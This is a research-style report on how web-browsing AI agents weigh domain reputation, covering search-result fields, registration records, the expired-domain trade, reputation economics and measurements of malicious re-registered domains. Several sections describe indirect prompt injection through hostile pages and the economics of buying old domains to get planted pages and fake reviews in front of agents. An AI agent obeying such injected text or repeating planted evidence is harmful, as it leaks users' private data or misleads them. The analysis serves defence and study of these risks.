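# Bought Domain Reputation and Web-Browsing AI Agents: How Far a Site's Past Shows That It Can Be Trusted

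## How a web page reaches an AI agent, and what domain reputation is

A web-browsing AI agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages, and answers a question or takes an action based on what it reads. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all do this when they search. Anyone can publish a web page, so the process needs a way to separate reliable sites from the rest. It relies largely on domain reputation, which is the standing a domain name has gained from its age, the links and citations pointing to it, its popularity and its clean record.

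A domain is a name such as example.com, which one party registers and pays for by the year. Its holder can create subdomains, such as shop.example.com, and let other people run them. Reputation attaches to the name, but control of the name can pass to someone else if the holder sells it, rents out part of it, loses it to a hacker or forgets to renew it. Some of the old trust and traffic usually survives the change, and security researchers call this residual trust. Before relying on a domain's reputation, an agent would need to know whether the party that earned it still controls the domain (ownership continuity), which ordinary search results don't show.

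### From a question to the context window

When a user asks an agent which accounting software suits a small charity, the agent first decides whether to search the web. Models differ widely in how often they do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825.

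When an agent searches, it rewrites the question as one or more short queries. In conversations that 613 users donated to the same study, nearly 80% of prompts had more than about 20 words, while almost all the resulting queries had fewer than 15. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, and some prompts produced well over ten. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, while Claude sent them one at a time. A publisher trying to reach the agent therefore has several chances, on the main question and on the follow-ups.

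A search index returns a ranked list of results for each query. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, describe a typical result as four fields: the address, the title, a snippet (the short summary beneath the title) and, when available, text extracted from the page. Their test system returned at most ten results per search. About 30% of the ordinary results they had saved had only snippet-level content, because paywalls and anti-scraping measures blocked the rest of the page. For those pages, an agent has little more than an address and a few lines of text, and the site's owner can write the description that the snippet comes from.

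The agent may then open a page. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, its reasoning models can search, open a page, and find a passage within a page. The text goes into the context window, the material that the model can draw on while writing its reply. How much text goes in depends on the developer's settings, and the text may be filtered first. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write a small program to filter the results and then read only the program's output.

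The agent repeats these steps until it is ready to answer, then cites only some of what it found, so the user may never learn about the rest. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more web addresses than it cites, and Amani and colleagues traced a non-trivial share of claims to search results that the answers did not credit.

Very little of this material relates to a site's history. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists four fields for each result: address, title, encrypted page content (which Anthropic's system decrypts for the model) and "page_age". The "page_age" field records when the site was last updated, not how old it is, so a ten-year-old domain that a new owner refilled yesterday could show yesterday's date. There is no field for the registration date, inbound links or owner, either here or in the result format that Chen and colleagues describe. An agent could look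 these things up with a suitable tool, but it seldom sees them in an ordinary search.

### Believing a page and obeying it

Text in the context window can do harm in two ways. First, the agent may believe a false page and repeat its claim as advice, which Chen and colleagues call endorsement. An example would be a made-up review of the accounting software that led the agent to recommend the product.

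The other harm comes when an agent obeys a hostile page. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a security firm's account of attacks on several browsers with built-in agents, attributes the weakness to the fact that models can't distinguish data from instructions. Any tool that brings web text into the conversation can therefore carry an injection. If the agent can also send requests to outside addresses, the injected text can make it leak the conversation, along with private data from any of the user's logged-in accounts it can read. Researchers have found hidden instructions of this kind on live web pages.

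A defence against one harm may not prevent the other. As Chen and colleagues point out, an agent can reject a planted instruction and still use planted evidence in its answer. The fake software review contains no command for a filter to catch. Reputation probably also plays a different part in each case. It helps a hostile page mainly by getting it found and opened, but a false page also needs it to make its claims credible to the agent.

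### Three channels for reputation

If the search result carries no reputation score, a site's reputation can reach the agent only through the search engine's ranking, the model's memory of known names, or a lookup tool or filter that the developer adds.

Search engines rank results partly by link authority, a score computed from the links that point to a page or site. In the best-known version, Google's PageRank, a link counts for more when it comes from a page that scores highly. The agent sees the resulting order but not the score. Amani and colleagues add that the search engines behind the chatbots return a limited number of results and favour particular domains, so the agent chooses from an already narrow list.

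Ordinary search rank does not fully determine which domains AI search engines cite, though. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared the domains that AI search engines cite with the top results on Google and Bing. Only 37% of the domains in its data appeared in both, although those tended to rank near the top of the Google and Bing results. The study also measured popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of domains. Researchers use it to estimate traffic, but a popularity ranking does not show who runs a domain.

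The ranking channel is easy to overlook in laboratory work. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker's page already appears in the search results, and that the attacker controls no real high-authority domain such as a government site or Wikipedia. Those assumptions are sensible for measuring how an agent handles a false page once it appears, but they leave out the main thing the buyer of an old, well-linked domain is paying for, which is help getting a page into the results.

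A model's training data contains many site names, and seeing a familiar one in a web address can sway its choice. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models choosing products, hotels and scholarly papers. When the researchers hid the addresses and source names in otherwise unchanged result lists, the models' preferences among sources weakened. Models also selected the same item more often when it carried the name of a source they preferred than when it carried the name of one they tended to avoid. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) suggests that models respond in much the same way to a brand's name and its web address, provided the two look alike.

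A model may have learned little about an obscure site, so its judgement may be a guess. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) borrows a distinction from research on human judgement between reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about a source, and presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about sources of its kind. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) shows a Llama model relying on such assumptions to rate unfamiliar domains. It gave gooddaytemple.com a low rating, which matched the verdict of the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check, but the reasons it gave were that it could find no information and that the name seemed vague. It misjudged migrationcenter.co.uk, which the service also rates low, after taking the name as a sign that the site specialised in UK immigration. These are single examples from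 one model family, but they suggest that a descriptive name can make a site seem credible even when it has no record, and the name is the one thing that every buyer of a domain is certain to get. A model's memory can also be out of date, since a model that learned a site's name before a sale still associates it with the previous owner's work.

The remaining channel exists only if a developer builds it. Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers restrict a search to a list of allowed domains or exclude a list of blocked ones. OpenAI accepts up to 100 entries in either list, and each entry also covers the domain's subdomains. The filters may occasionally fail. One developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests.

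An allowed list has a more basic limitation because it identifies a domain's name, not its owner. If an approved domain is sold and nobody edits the list, the new owner's pages pass the filter. Pages on any subdomain that an approved domain's owner has rented out also pass.

Developers can also have the agent look up when a domain was registered or check it against a blocklist, which is a list of domains that someone has linked to spam, malware or fraud. A blocklist helps only after somebody has noticed the abuse. The value of a registration lookup depends on how the domain changed hands, even though the lookup draws on official data.

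### Registration records and the life of a lapsed domain

A registry manages all the domain names under a given ending. Verisign, for example, operates .com and .net. Registrars such as GoDaddy and Gandi sell individual names to customers and pass the details to the registry. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, sets common rules for generic endings such as .com and .org, while national authorities set the rules for country endings such as .uk and .de.

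The public entry for a domain is its WHOIS record, named after the old lookup service. The Registration Data Access Protocol replaced that service as the definitive source for generic domains on 28 January 2025 (ICANN, 2025), but the old name remains in common use. The record typically gives a creation date and an expiry date. It used to give the holder's name and contact details too, but registries now often redact these or replace them with privacy-protected substitutes (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, *Echoes of the Past*), which makes it hard to verify from the record whether a domain has a new owner.

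A generic domain whose holder stops paying usually goes through these phases:

| Phase | Usual length | What happens | Creation date if the domain changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period after expiry | About 30 to 45 days | The holder can still renew; the registrar may auction the name | Stays the same |
| Redemption | 30 days | The domain stops working; the former holder can restore it, usually for a higher fee | No sale at this stage |
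| Pending delete | 5 days | The registration awaits deletion | No sale at this stage |
| Release | From deletion onwards | Anyone can register the name, first come, first served | Starts afresh |

The process takes up to 80 days, which matches the total from the figures in Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle*. It can be shorter because ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* lets registrars delete a registration at any time after it expires. Registrars must send at least two reminders before expiry and, if the name has been neither renewed nor deleted, another within five days after expiry. The policy also requires nearly all generic registries to offer the 30-day redemption period. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* puts the final purge five days after redemption ends. Country registries may offer a shorter recovery window or none.

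Registrars auction expired domains during the grace period because of how registries bill them. Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017), in *Game of Registrars*, explain that the registry renews an expired domain automatically and gives the registrar 45 days to cancel before the fee falls due. In that time the registrar can offer its customer's domain for sale at almost no risk, and delete it if nobody bids. The former holder receives nothing from the sale. At the time of the study, Gandi gave customers the full 45 days to renew at no extra charge, whereas GoDaddy raised its fee on day 19 and opened an auction on day 26.

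A deleted domain name can go to a new holder within a second. "Drop-catch" services flood the registry with requests around the moment of release, for customers who ordered the name in advance. A name registered again after deletion is called a re-registered or dropcatch domain. Infoblox, a network security company, counted about 50,400 of them a day under generic endings in the first half of 2026.

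### Why the creation date can mislead

The creation date marks the start of the current registration, which can differ from both the date the name was first used and the date the present owner took over. A sale or auction before deletion transfers the existing registration, so the old date stays. Registering a name after deletion starts a new registration with a new date, even if the gap lasted a fraction of a second. The registrar Dynadot explains in *If I win a domain in the Expired Auction* that a name created on 1 February 2015 keeps that date when a new owner wins it in the company's expired auction.

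An agent that used the creation date as a test of trust could therefore go wrong in both directions. A domain created in 2015 may have a new owner who bought it last week, while one registered last week may have ten years of inbound links that search engines still credit, and models may retain information about the name from training. A rule against young domains would catch dropcatch buyers, along with every honest newcomer, but would miss buyers who got their domains at auction. Lauinger and colleagues describe the same gap in security tools that screen domains at creation, which miss sales before deletion because those sales create no new registration.

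Keeping old registration records helps with part of the problem. Infoblox flags a dropcatch domain when a name it has seen before reappears with a new creation date, and Muzammil and colleagues compare new registrations with past WHOIS entries. A single lookup of the current record cannot do this, because that record doesn't show the earlier registration. The comparison fails for many country-code domains, whose registries publish no creation dates, and Infoblox's count leaves out domains that changed hands before deletion. Comparing records also misses hacked sites and rented subdomains, because the registration need not change in those cases.

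## Theory: what a reputation that can be bought can prove

Better registration records could show an agent that a domain has a new owner, but not whether that owner deserves the trust the previous one earned. Economists have studied the same problem in firms and online sellers. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of that work, defines a seller's reputation as what buyers believe about the seller's skill and behaviour, based on past dealings, third-party reports and other clues.

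A good reputation can justify trust in two ways. Past performance is evidence of ability, which tends to last, so a site that has published accurate reviews for ten years probably employs people who know how to test products. A reputation also gives its owner a reason to behave well, because they could lose it. After a sale, the people who showed that ability may have left, and the buyer has a reason to protect the reputation only if they plan to keep the name long enough to be harmed by losing it. Someone who buys an old accounting blog to run fake software reviews for three months has little reason to protect it.

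### Who buys a good name

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the firm changes hands. In this model, names always trade, and there is no equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy) where only good firms buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006) explain why in *Observable Reputation Trading*. Bad newcomers have a particular interest in buying a reputation because, unlike good newcomers, they can't build one by doing good work.

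Even when reputations can be bought, a good name carries some information, because some names still belong to the people who earned them. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, summarise Tadelis's result as showing that a market for reputations reduces their signalling value but does not eliminate it.

A high price for a good name may not keep bad buyers out. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better firms can't set themselves apart by buying better names. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) finds that abler owners cannot outbid less able ones for good reputations. If domains behave similarly, the price of an old domain reflects its record but is weak evidence of what the buyer intends.

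The same work contains an argument for letting owners sell names. An owner close to retirement keeps making an effort because a good name will fetch a good price. According to the working-paper version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, the market for names can collapse if changes of ownership become public, which removes some of that incentive. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that good firms are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks on retirement, but that trade can lower what their reputations earn them while they work. The editor of a small review site may likewise keep it honest partly in the hope of selling it, but an agent that reads the site after the sale gets no benefit from that incentive.

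Hakenes and Peitz reach a more hopeful result for businesses whose customers can see the change of owner. Their example is a German doctor's practice that is sold when the doctor retires. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees, but they can judge the new doctor only after a treatment. A bad doctor soon loses many of them, so a practice with many private patients is worth more to a good doctor, who outbids the bad one. Patients are therefore right to stay, but an average of 30% of private patients leave anyway, according to a guidebook that Hakenes and Peitz cite.

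This result depends on customers who learn from experience and leave if the service is bad. An agent answering one question rarely finds out whether a page's advice was good, and it seldom sees the change of owner either. The market for old domains therefore looks closer to Tadelis's model, although a search engine that tracks how people use a site could partly fill the role of those customers.

### What newcomers pay

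An agent could ignore reputation and treat new sites like old ones. Friedman and Resnick show why this goes wrong when new names are cheap. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points while the cooperator loses 1. A public record shows what each name has done.

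Everyone can cooperate when nobody can change names, because other players punish a cheat in the next round. But a cheat who can freely change names can come back as a newcomer. Players can deter this by treating newcomers badly until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and prove that no equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation than this one in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

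The dues lower the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players replaced by newcomers each round. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the average payoff is about 0.95. Nearly all of the loss comes from mistreating newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured dues of this kind in a real market. An established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual identity and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more under the old identity, by 8.1% of the selling price. Because the same man made every sale, the difference came from the name. If he had sold the account, its new owner could presumably have collected the premium.

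An agent or search engine that favours established sites puts new ones at a similar disadvantage. A newcomer can avoid this by buying an old domain, without first showing any good behaviour.

### Why link scores survive a sale

Link authority shows the problem most exactly, because its best-known version is a short formula. The tutorial site Lucidar gives PageRank as:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

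PR(A) is the score of page A, and T1 to Tn are the pages that link to it. C(T1) is the number of links out of page T1, so a page divides its influence among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. The scores depend on each other, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

An invented web has four pages: a newspaper, a library, an old blog and a new shop. The newspaper links to the library and the blog, the library links to the blog, and the blog links back to the newspaper. The shop links to the newspaper, but no page links to the shop.

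| Page | Before the blog's sale | After the sale, same links | After the buyer points the blog's link at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Library | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Old blog | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| New shop | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.13 |

The blog gets half of the newspaper's score and all of the library's, so its score is 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.774 + 0.808), or about 1.49. Suppose a stranger buys the blog and replaces every article. The score stays at 1.49, because the formula contains only the scores of the linking pages, the number of links on them and d. The score changes only when somebody changes a link.

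The last column shows the scores after the buyer replaces the blog's link to the newspaper with a link to the shop. The shop's score rises from 0.15 to 1.13, which is higher than the newspaper's, although no independent site has ever linked to the shop.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, list buying expired domains among the ways to collect inbound links, and note that links to a dead site remain for some time. In their model, a spammer can write anything on his own pages and can add links to some pages owned by others, such as in blog comments, but he can't edit most of the web. Buying an expired domain gives him links from pages he couldn't have edited.

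High link authority was an unreliable sign of honesty even two decades ago. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report on a sample of sites from the AltaVista search engine's August 2003 index, sorted into 20 groups by PageRank. Of the 748 sites that reviewers could classify, 18% were spam. The share was almost 20% in the second-highest group and almost half in the ninth and tenth. The sample had only 50 sites per group, so the figures for single groups are rough. They also don't show how many of the spammers had bought old domains.

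PageRank is now only one element of the complex quality score Google uses in ranking, according to PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*. In an interview record released by the U.S. Department of Justice, a Google engineer described PageRank as a signal of distance from a known good source. A change of owner doesn't change that distance. The engineer also called the quality score largely static and tied mostly to the site, not to the user's query. A new owner would therefore benefit from the site's earlier score for some time.

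Google also has data on how people behave. Another U.S. Department of Justice record of an interview, with Google's Pandu Nayak, describes a signal called Navboost, which uses the most recent 13 months of data to measure how often users click on a document for a given query. If a new owner disappointed visitors, the site might lose rank, but for the first few months most of the recorded clicks could date from the previous owner's time.

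In BusinessGhana's *Scammers snatch up expired domains vexing Google*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, Google's Danny Sullivan said that the search engine can also tell when domains change owners, but that a purchased site isn't necessarily spam. Patrick Stox of Ahrefs, which sells link data, said in the same article that Google drops the link signals when a site goes offline and has never made clear whether they return for a new owner. He thought they more than likely do if similar content comes back, but that Google would probably ignore most of them if a technology site became a food blog. If Stox is right, a careful buyer would stay close to the old site's subject, which also makes the change harder for an agent to notice.

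Google's spam policy now covers expired domain abuse. TheDomains' *Google adds Expired Domains Abuse to their report spam tools* (2024) quotes the company's warning that the practice can mislead users into thinking new content belongs to the older site. But whether the policy applies depends on the buyer's purpose, which neither a link score nor a registration record shows.

### What an agent can infer from a good reputation

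If we know the rates, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much this weakens reputation as evidence. The rates here are invented. Suppose that 2% of the pages an agent finds are hostile, and that 60% of honest pages pass a reputation test. The table applies these rates to 10,000 pages.

| | 5% of hostile pages pass | Attackers buy domains and 40% pass |
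|---|---|---|
| Honest pages that pass | 5,880 | 5,880 |
| Hostile pages that pass | 10 | 80 |
| Chance that a passing page is hostile | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| Honest pages that fail | 3,920 | 3,920 |
| Hostile pages that fail | 190 | 120 |

The first probability is (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.60), or about 0.17%. Raising the pass rate of hostile pages to 40% makes it about 1.3%, nearly eight times as high. That is still below the 2% the agent started with, so the test helps, but far less than before.

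The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the honest pages' pass rate to the hostile pages' pass rate. If honest pages pass 60% of the time and hostile ones 5%, a pass divides the odds that a page is hostile by 12. If hostile pages pass 40% of the time, it divides those odds by only 1.5. If they also passed 60% of the time, a pass would provide no evidence either way, and at higher rates it would count slightly against a page.

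The overall figure of 2% may also be too low for profitable questions. Attackers have more reason to buy domains that rank for questions about loans or software than for questions about medieval poetry. If 20% of the pages on such a profitable question were hostile, 2% of the pages that passed would be hostile at the lower pass rate and about 14% at the higher one.

False rejection, the refusal of legitimate sources, also becomes harder to justify once attackers start buying domains. An agent that ignored every failing page would still lose 3,920 honest pages, but it would avoid only 120 hostile pages instead of 190.

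### The attacker's break-even point

The share of hostile pages that pass depends on whether buying a reputation pays. It does when:

price of the domain < expected gain per visit × number of visits

The price should include the cost of filling the site with content, minus what the buyer expects to get from reselling the domain. Only visits made before a search engine or blocklist catches the site count.

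For an attack on agents, the gain per visit depends on the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent does or recommends what the attacker wants. Suppose the agent recommends the attacker's product on 10% of visits, 5% of those users buy it, and each sale earns the attacker $40. The expected gain is 0.10 × 0.05 × $40, or $0.20 a visit. One dealer in the BusinessGhana article asked $350 to $5,500 for a domain. At $0.20 a visit, a $2,000 domain pays for itself after 10,000 visits.

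At 100 visits a day, breaking even takes 100 days. If a search engine removed the site after 30 days, the attacker would have earned $600, for a net loss of $1,400. A defence that halved the attack success rate would double the break-even point to 20,000 visits. So imperfect detection can make this attack unprofitable, but it has to be fairly quick.

A bought domain can be profitable even with few visits if one successful attack is worth a lot. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection to steal $5,000 from a single user recovers the domain's price at once. The buyer also pays only once for a domain that can host thousands of pages, each aimed at a different question.

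### Ways to get someone else's reputation

Buying a domain is only one of the options. The table compares what each one carries over.

| Route | Creation date | Inbound links | Name and record | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a lapsed domain | New if the registry deleted the name; unchanged if sold before that | Those that other sites have not removed | Whole name, with any lasting penalties | Nobody, in the ordinary course |
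| Buying a live site | Unchanged | All | Whole name, plus existing pages and readers | Nobody, in the ordinary course |
| Renting a section | Unchanged | The host's; the section may gain from them | Host's name in the address | The host |
| Hacking a site or domain | Unchanged | All | Whole name, until someone reports the abuse | The owner, once aware |
| Taking over an abandoned subdomain | The parent's, unchanged | Links to the subdomain, if any remain | Parent's name in the address | The parent's owner |
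| Posting on a trusted platform | The platform's, unchanged | The platform's; a new post starts with none of its own | Platform's name in the address | The platform |

A lapsed domain can give its new holder more than a reputation. Infoblox notes that the new holder may also receive email meant for the old one and visitors from other sites. In one of its cases, a marketing service let a domain expire after a larger company acquired the business, but major media websites still had code that loaded files from it. The requests failed for years, apparently without anyone noticing. In February 2026 someone else registered the domain and began sending those sites' visitors to malware. The attack relied on the code left on those sites and had little to do with the domain's reputation.

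Hackers can take a domain without breaking into the website. In 2024 the security news site Krebs on Security described hijackings in which attackers exploit weak checks at companies running the domain name system to claim names that belong to other customers. Researchers at the security firm Eclypsium estimated that about a million domains were exposed and that attackers had hijacked at least 30,000 since 2019. The real owner of a hijacked domain may still be paying for its registration.

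An abandoned subdomain poses a smaller version of the same problem. *Dangling DNS* (Bachu, 2026) gives the example of a company that points an address such as analytics.mycompany.com at a cloud service, then closes the service but forgets to remove the pointer. If an outsider claims the same service name, the company's address leads to the outsider's page. Bachu argues that agents automatically trust such an address, but the article doesn't test how agents behave, and it appeared on the site of Akamai, which sells a tool for finding forgotten pointers. The takeover is possible whether or not agents trust the address.

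These routes differ in how far the original owner remains involved. With a rented section, a hacked page or a platform post, the party that earned the reputation still controls the rest of the site, so the agent would need to know who controls the specific page. When an attacker buys the whole domain, the original owner no longer controls any of it, and the new owner has no reason to remove the hostile pages.

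### When the price keeps attackers out

The best argument for still relying on reputation is that it costs money. Someone can register a new domain for a few dollars but can't mass-produce ten years of links from newspapers and universities. There is some historical support for the idea that cost matters. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina write that large groups of spam sites were once prohibitively expensive and became very common as registration and hosting costs fell.

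Price deters attackers most when they need many domains and earn little from each. The domains for an SEO farm of 1,000 sites would cost $10,000 if new, at an assumed $10 each, and $2 million if established, at $2,000 each. A rule that favours established sites could therefore stop much of the cheapest spam, even if some attackers bought established domains to get past it.

The buyer also has to lose the money when caught. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis of entry fees, a cheat who abandons a damaged name must pay again for a new one. Stox observes that Google penalties can follow a domain to its next owner, which lowers the resale price a caught attacker can get. If a domain kept its standing after the abuse came to light, the attacker could recover much of the price by selling it.

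A fee also excludes people who can't afford it. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 point, so a fee must be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 over a lifetime in the game, so would never join. On the web, a price that keeps out a well-funded fraudster could likewise be far more than an honest person starting a local news site can afford. That person can still earn a reputation slowly instead of buying one, but an agent that relies heavily on reputation may ignore the site in the meantime.

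The price of an old domain can deter only attackers who need to buy one. Some attackers can post on a trusted platform for free, and some planted pages mislead agents even without a reputable domain.

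## Measurements of the trade in expired domains

Buyers re-register tens of thousands of lapsed domains every day. The best recent figures come from Infoblox and from Muzammil and colleagues. Infoblox published a three-part series on the trade in August 2026, and Muzammil and colleagues ran a detection system called EchoLoc on Infoblox's data in the summer of 2025. Infoblox has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection against dangerous domains, and some of the EchoLoc researchers work there. Readers can check the number of re-registrations against outside records, but not how many of the domains are malicious.

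### How many names come back

Infoblox counted about 50,400 re-registrations a day in early 2026, or about 65,000 including the country endings it could measure. Re-registered names made up nearly 20% of new registrations under generic endings. The share was 24.5% in .com and almost 30% in .net and .xyz.

EchoLoc's results seem to contradict this. Over 32 days from 11 July 2025, the system found 1.5 million re-registrations, which Muzammil and colleagues report as only 1.04% of the 144.6 million registrations they observed. But the daily average of about 46,600 is close to Infoblox's count, so the gap between 1% and 20% must come from the total registrations used to calculate each percentage.

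EchoLoc's 144.6 million domains can't all be new registrations. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), a study by the consulting group Interisle based on the reports that registries file with ICANN, counts just under 85 million new generic domains in all of 2025. The study also cites Infoblox's own figure for that year, 100.8 million newly observed domains under generic and country endings together. According to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 392.5 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q1 2026*, 392.5 million domains existed worldwide. EchoLoc's total would mean that people had registered more than a third of that number in about a month.

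Muzammil and colleagues call the same figure "new DNS registrations" in one place and "total WHOIS registrations" in another. Their data feed supplies records for millions of domains a day, so the total probably includes existing domains whose records had merely come up for an update. Replacing it with Infoblox's 2025 figure removes most of the disagreement:

| Count | Re-registrations a day | All new registrations a day | Re-registered share |
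|---|---|---|---|
| Infoblox, generic endings, early 2026 | 50,400 | About 250,000 (implied) | Nearly 20% |
| Infoblox, with country endings, early 2026 | 65,000 | About 325,000 (implied) | About 20% |
| EchoLoc, with its own total, summer 2025 | 46,600 | 4.5 million | 1% |
| EchoLoc, with Infoblox's total for 2025 | 46,600 | 276,000 | 17% |

The .com figures allow a closer comparison. EchoLoc found 746,717 re-registered .com domains, or about 23,300 a day. Interisle counted 39.5 million new .com domains in 2025, or about 108,000 a day, which makes the re-registered share about 22%. Infoblox's figure for the following year is close, at 24.5%. The estimate of roughly one in five therefore looks sound, and the 1% figure looks too low.

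Many of these names have had little time to build a reputation. More than half of EchoLoc's re-registered domains first appeared in 2023 or later, so they were at most about two and a half years old. The supply of names with a decade of inbound links is much smaller than the daily count. However, the count leaves out expired domains that registrars auction before deletion, and those may well be more valuable.

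Buyers also have different purposes. Infoblox mentions investors who hope to resell domains and security researchers who want to keep them from criminals, but it couldn't work out what share of the domains each group bought. A domain that an investor is holding can look much like one that a business is about to use. Infoblox once lost one of its own domains because it missed the renewal emails. The new owner asked for $40,000, and the price has since risen above $52,000.

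Some criminals look for expired domains with terrible reputations because the domains' old connections are still useful. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes three groups that collect expired domains previously used by other criminals. Thousands of hacked websites still contain code that contacts these domains, so whoever registers one can send the sites' visitors to scams without hacking anything. One group controls more than 500 domains and another more than 700.

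### How many are malicious

Muzammil and colleagues built EchoLoc to find harmful re-registered domains that still receive traffic. It starts with lookups, the requests computers make to the domain name system to find a site's numerical address. Infoblox's customers, mostly businesses, looked up about 66,000 of the 1.5 million domains after they were re-registered. Infoblox's threat data already covered about 43,100 of those, leaving the other 22,900 for EchoLoc to assess.

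EchoLoc first uses a web-scraping tool to save a screenshot of each site and the page's code. It then groups pages that look alike, picks one at random from each group, and gives the others the same verdict. This cut the work by 55%, but a mistake about the selected page spreads to its whole group. OpenAI's GPT-4o examines each selected page and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how likely the page is to be malicious and one for the model's confidence. It also names a category, such as gambling, and writes a short explanation. A random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many decision trees, makes the final judgement from GPT-4o's output, the screenshot and the page's code.

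To train and test the classifier, a security professional labelled 2,000 re-registered domains by hand, 26% of them as malicious. The researchers compared three versions:

| Information given to the classifier | Precision for malicious sites | Recall for malicious sites |
|---|---|---|
| Page code and screenshot | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o's assessment | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| All of these | 0.95 | 0.95 |

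A precision of 0.95 means that the professional had labelled 95% of the flagged sites malicious, and a recall of 0.95 means that the classifier flagged 95% of the sites with that label. The classifier missed very few malicious sites when it used GPT-4o's assessment alone, but it raised more false alarms. It missed about one malicious site in six when it used only the code and screenshot.

The final count was 9,171 malicious domains, or 13.9% of the 66,000 that customers had looked up. About 5,330 of these were already in Infoblox's threat data. The classifier added the other 3,841, and its accuracy figures apply only to those. The 13.9% rate does not cover the roughly 1.4 million other re-registered domains, which no customer looked up.

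Gambling accounts for much of the total. Muzammil and colleagues give categories only for the 3,841 newly found domains, of which GPT-4o classed 3,039 as gambling, 312 as adult content and 308 as scams. These domains make up about 17% of the sites EchoLoc had to classify, and the 802 not classed as gambling make up 3.5%.

There are reasons to count at least some gambling sites. In one of the paper's examples, a domain that served a local golf club for nearly two decades now promotes an unofficial slot-machine app, and modified apps of this kind can carry malware. The old club clearly no longer controls the name. But a page of betting links poses little danger to an agent researching accounting software, because the agent would have no reason to use it. So 13.9% is probably the wrong starting point for estimating how often re-registered domains mislead agents.

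EchoLoc could also have missed some harmful sites. Criminals can use cloaking, showing people one version of a page and automated visitors another. One group in *Dropcatch Scavengers* sends scanners a harmless copy of a well-known drawing library, and adds its malicious code only when the request comes through a hacked site. EchoLoc saved pages from 88% of the sites it was meant to classify, and the published totals seem to count the other 12% as benign. A benign verdict also applies only to the page as it was when saved, so a buyer could start with an innocent page and change it later.

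The results don't show that re-registered domains are more dangerous than other new registrations. Interisle found that 10% of the generic domains created in 2025 were on blocklists by May 2026, and it projects that bad actors bought about 20% of them. Infoblox classed 25.1% of the domains it first saw in 2025 as malicious or suspicious. These studies define abuse differently, but the 13.9% for re-registered domains is within the range of their figures. SC Media's *Cybercriminals invest millions in expired domains for illicit activities* (2026), a news brief on the Infoblox series, says that re-registered domains are arguably riskier than newly registered ones. That could be true if their old reputation helps them get past security checks, but the malicious share alone doesn't show it.

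### What the largest known buyer paid

Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) describes in detail one buyer, which the company calls Sable Squirrel and which controls more than 10,000 domains. Most of them support illegal football streams in Vietnamese, which attract fans and direct them to betting sites that the operator also appears to control. Many of the domains are cheap new names based on its streaming brands. Others are expired domains it bought at auction, whose former owners include news organisations, charities, a French football club, a policy blog and a cybersecurity company.

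Infoblox estimates that Sable Squirrel has spent more than $7 million on expired domains. It found prices for about 160 of them, totalling just over $430,000, or roughly $2,700 each, and extrapolated to the operator's other domains. At that average, $7 million would buy about 2,600 domains, around a quarter of the 10,000.

SC Media reports that the $7 million bought more than 10,000 expired domains, but this count wrongly includes the cheap new registrations. The resulting average of about $700 is much lower than the price of an established name.

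The $430,000 total is the firmest figure. The $2,700 average covers only the 160 domains that Infoblox could price, and if expensive sales leave better records, the average for the rest would be lower. A few very expensive purchases could also have raised the average. Still, it falls within the range of $350 to $5,500 that one dealer quoted in the BusinessGhana article.

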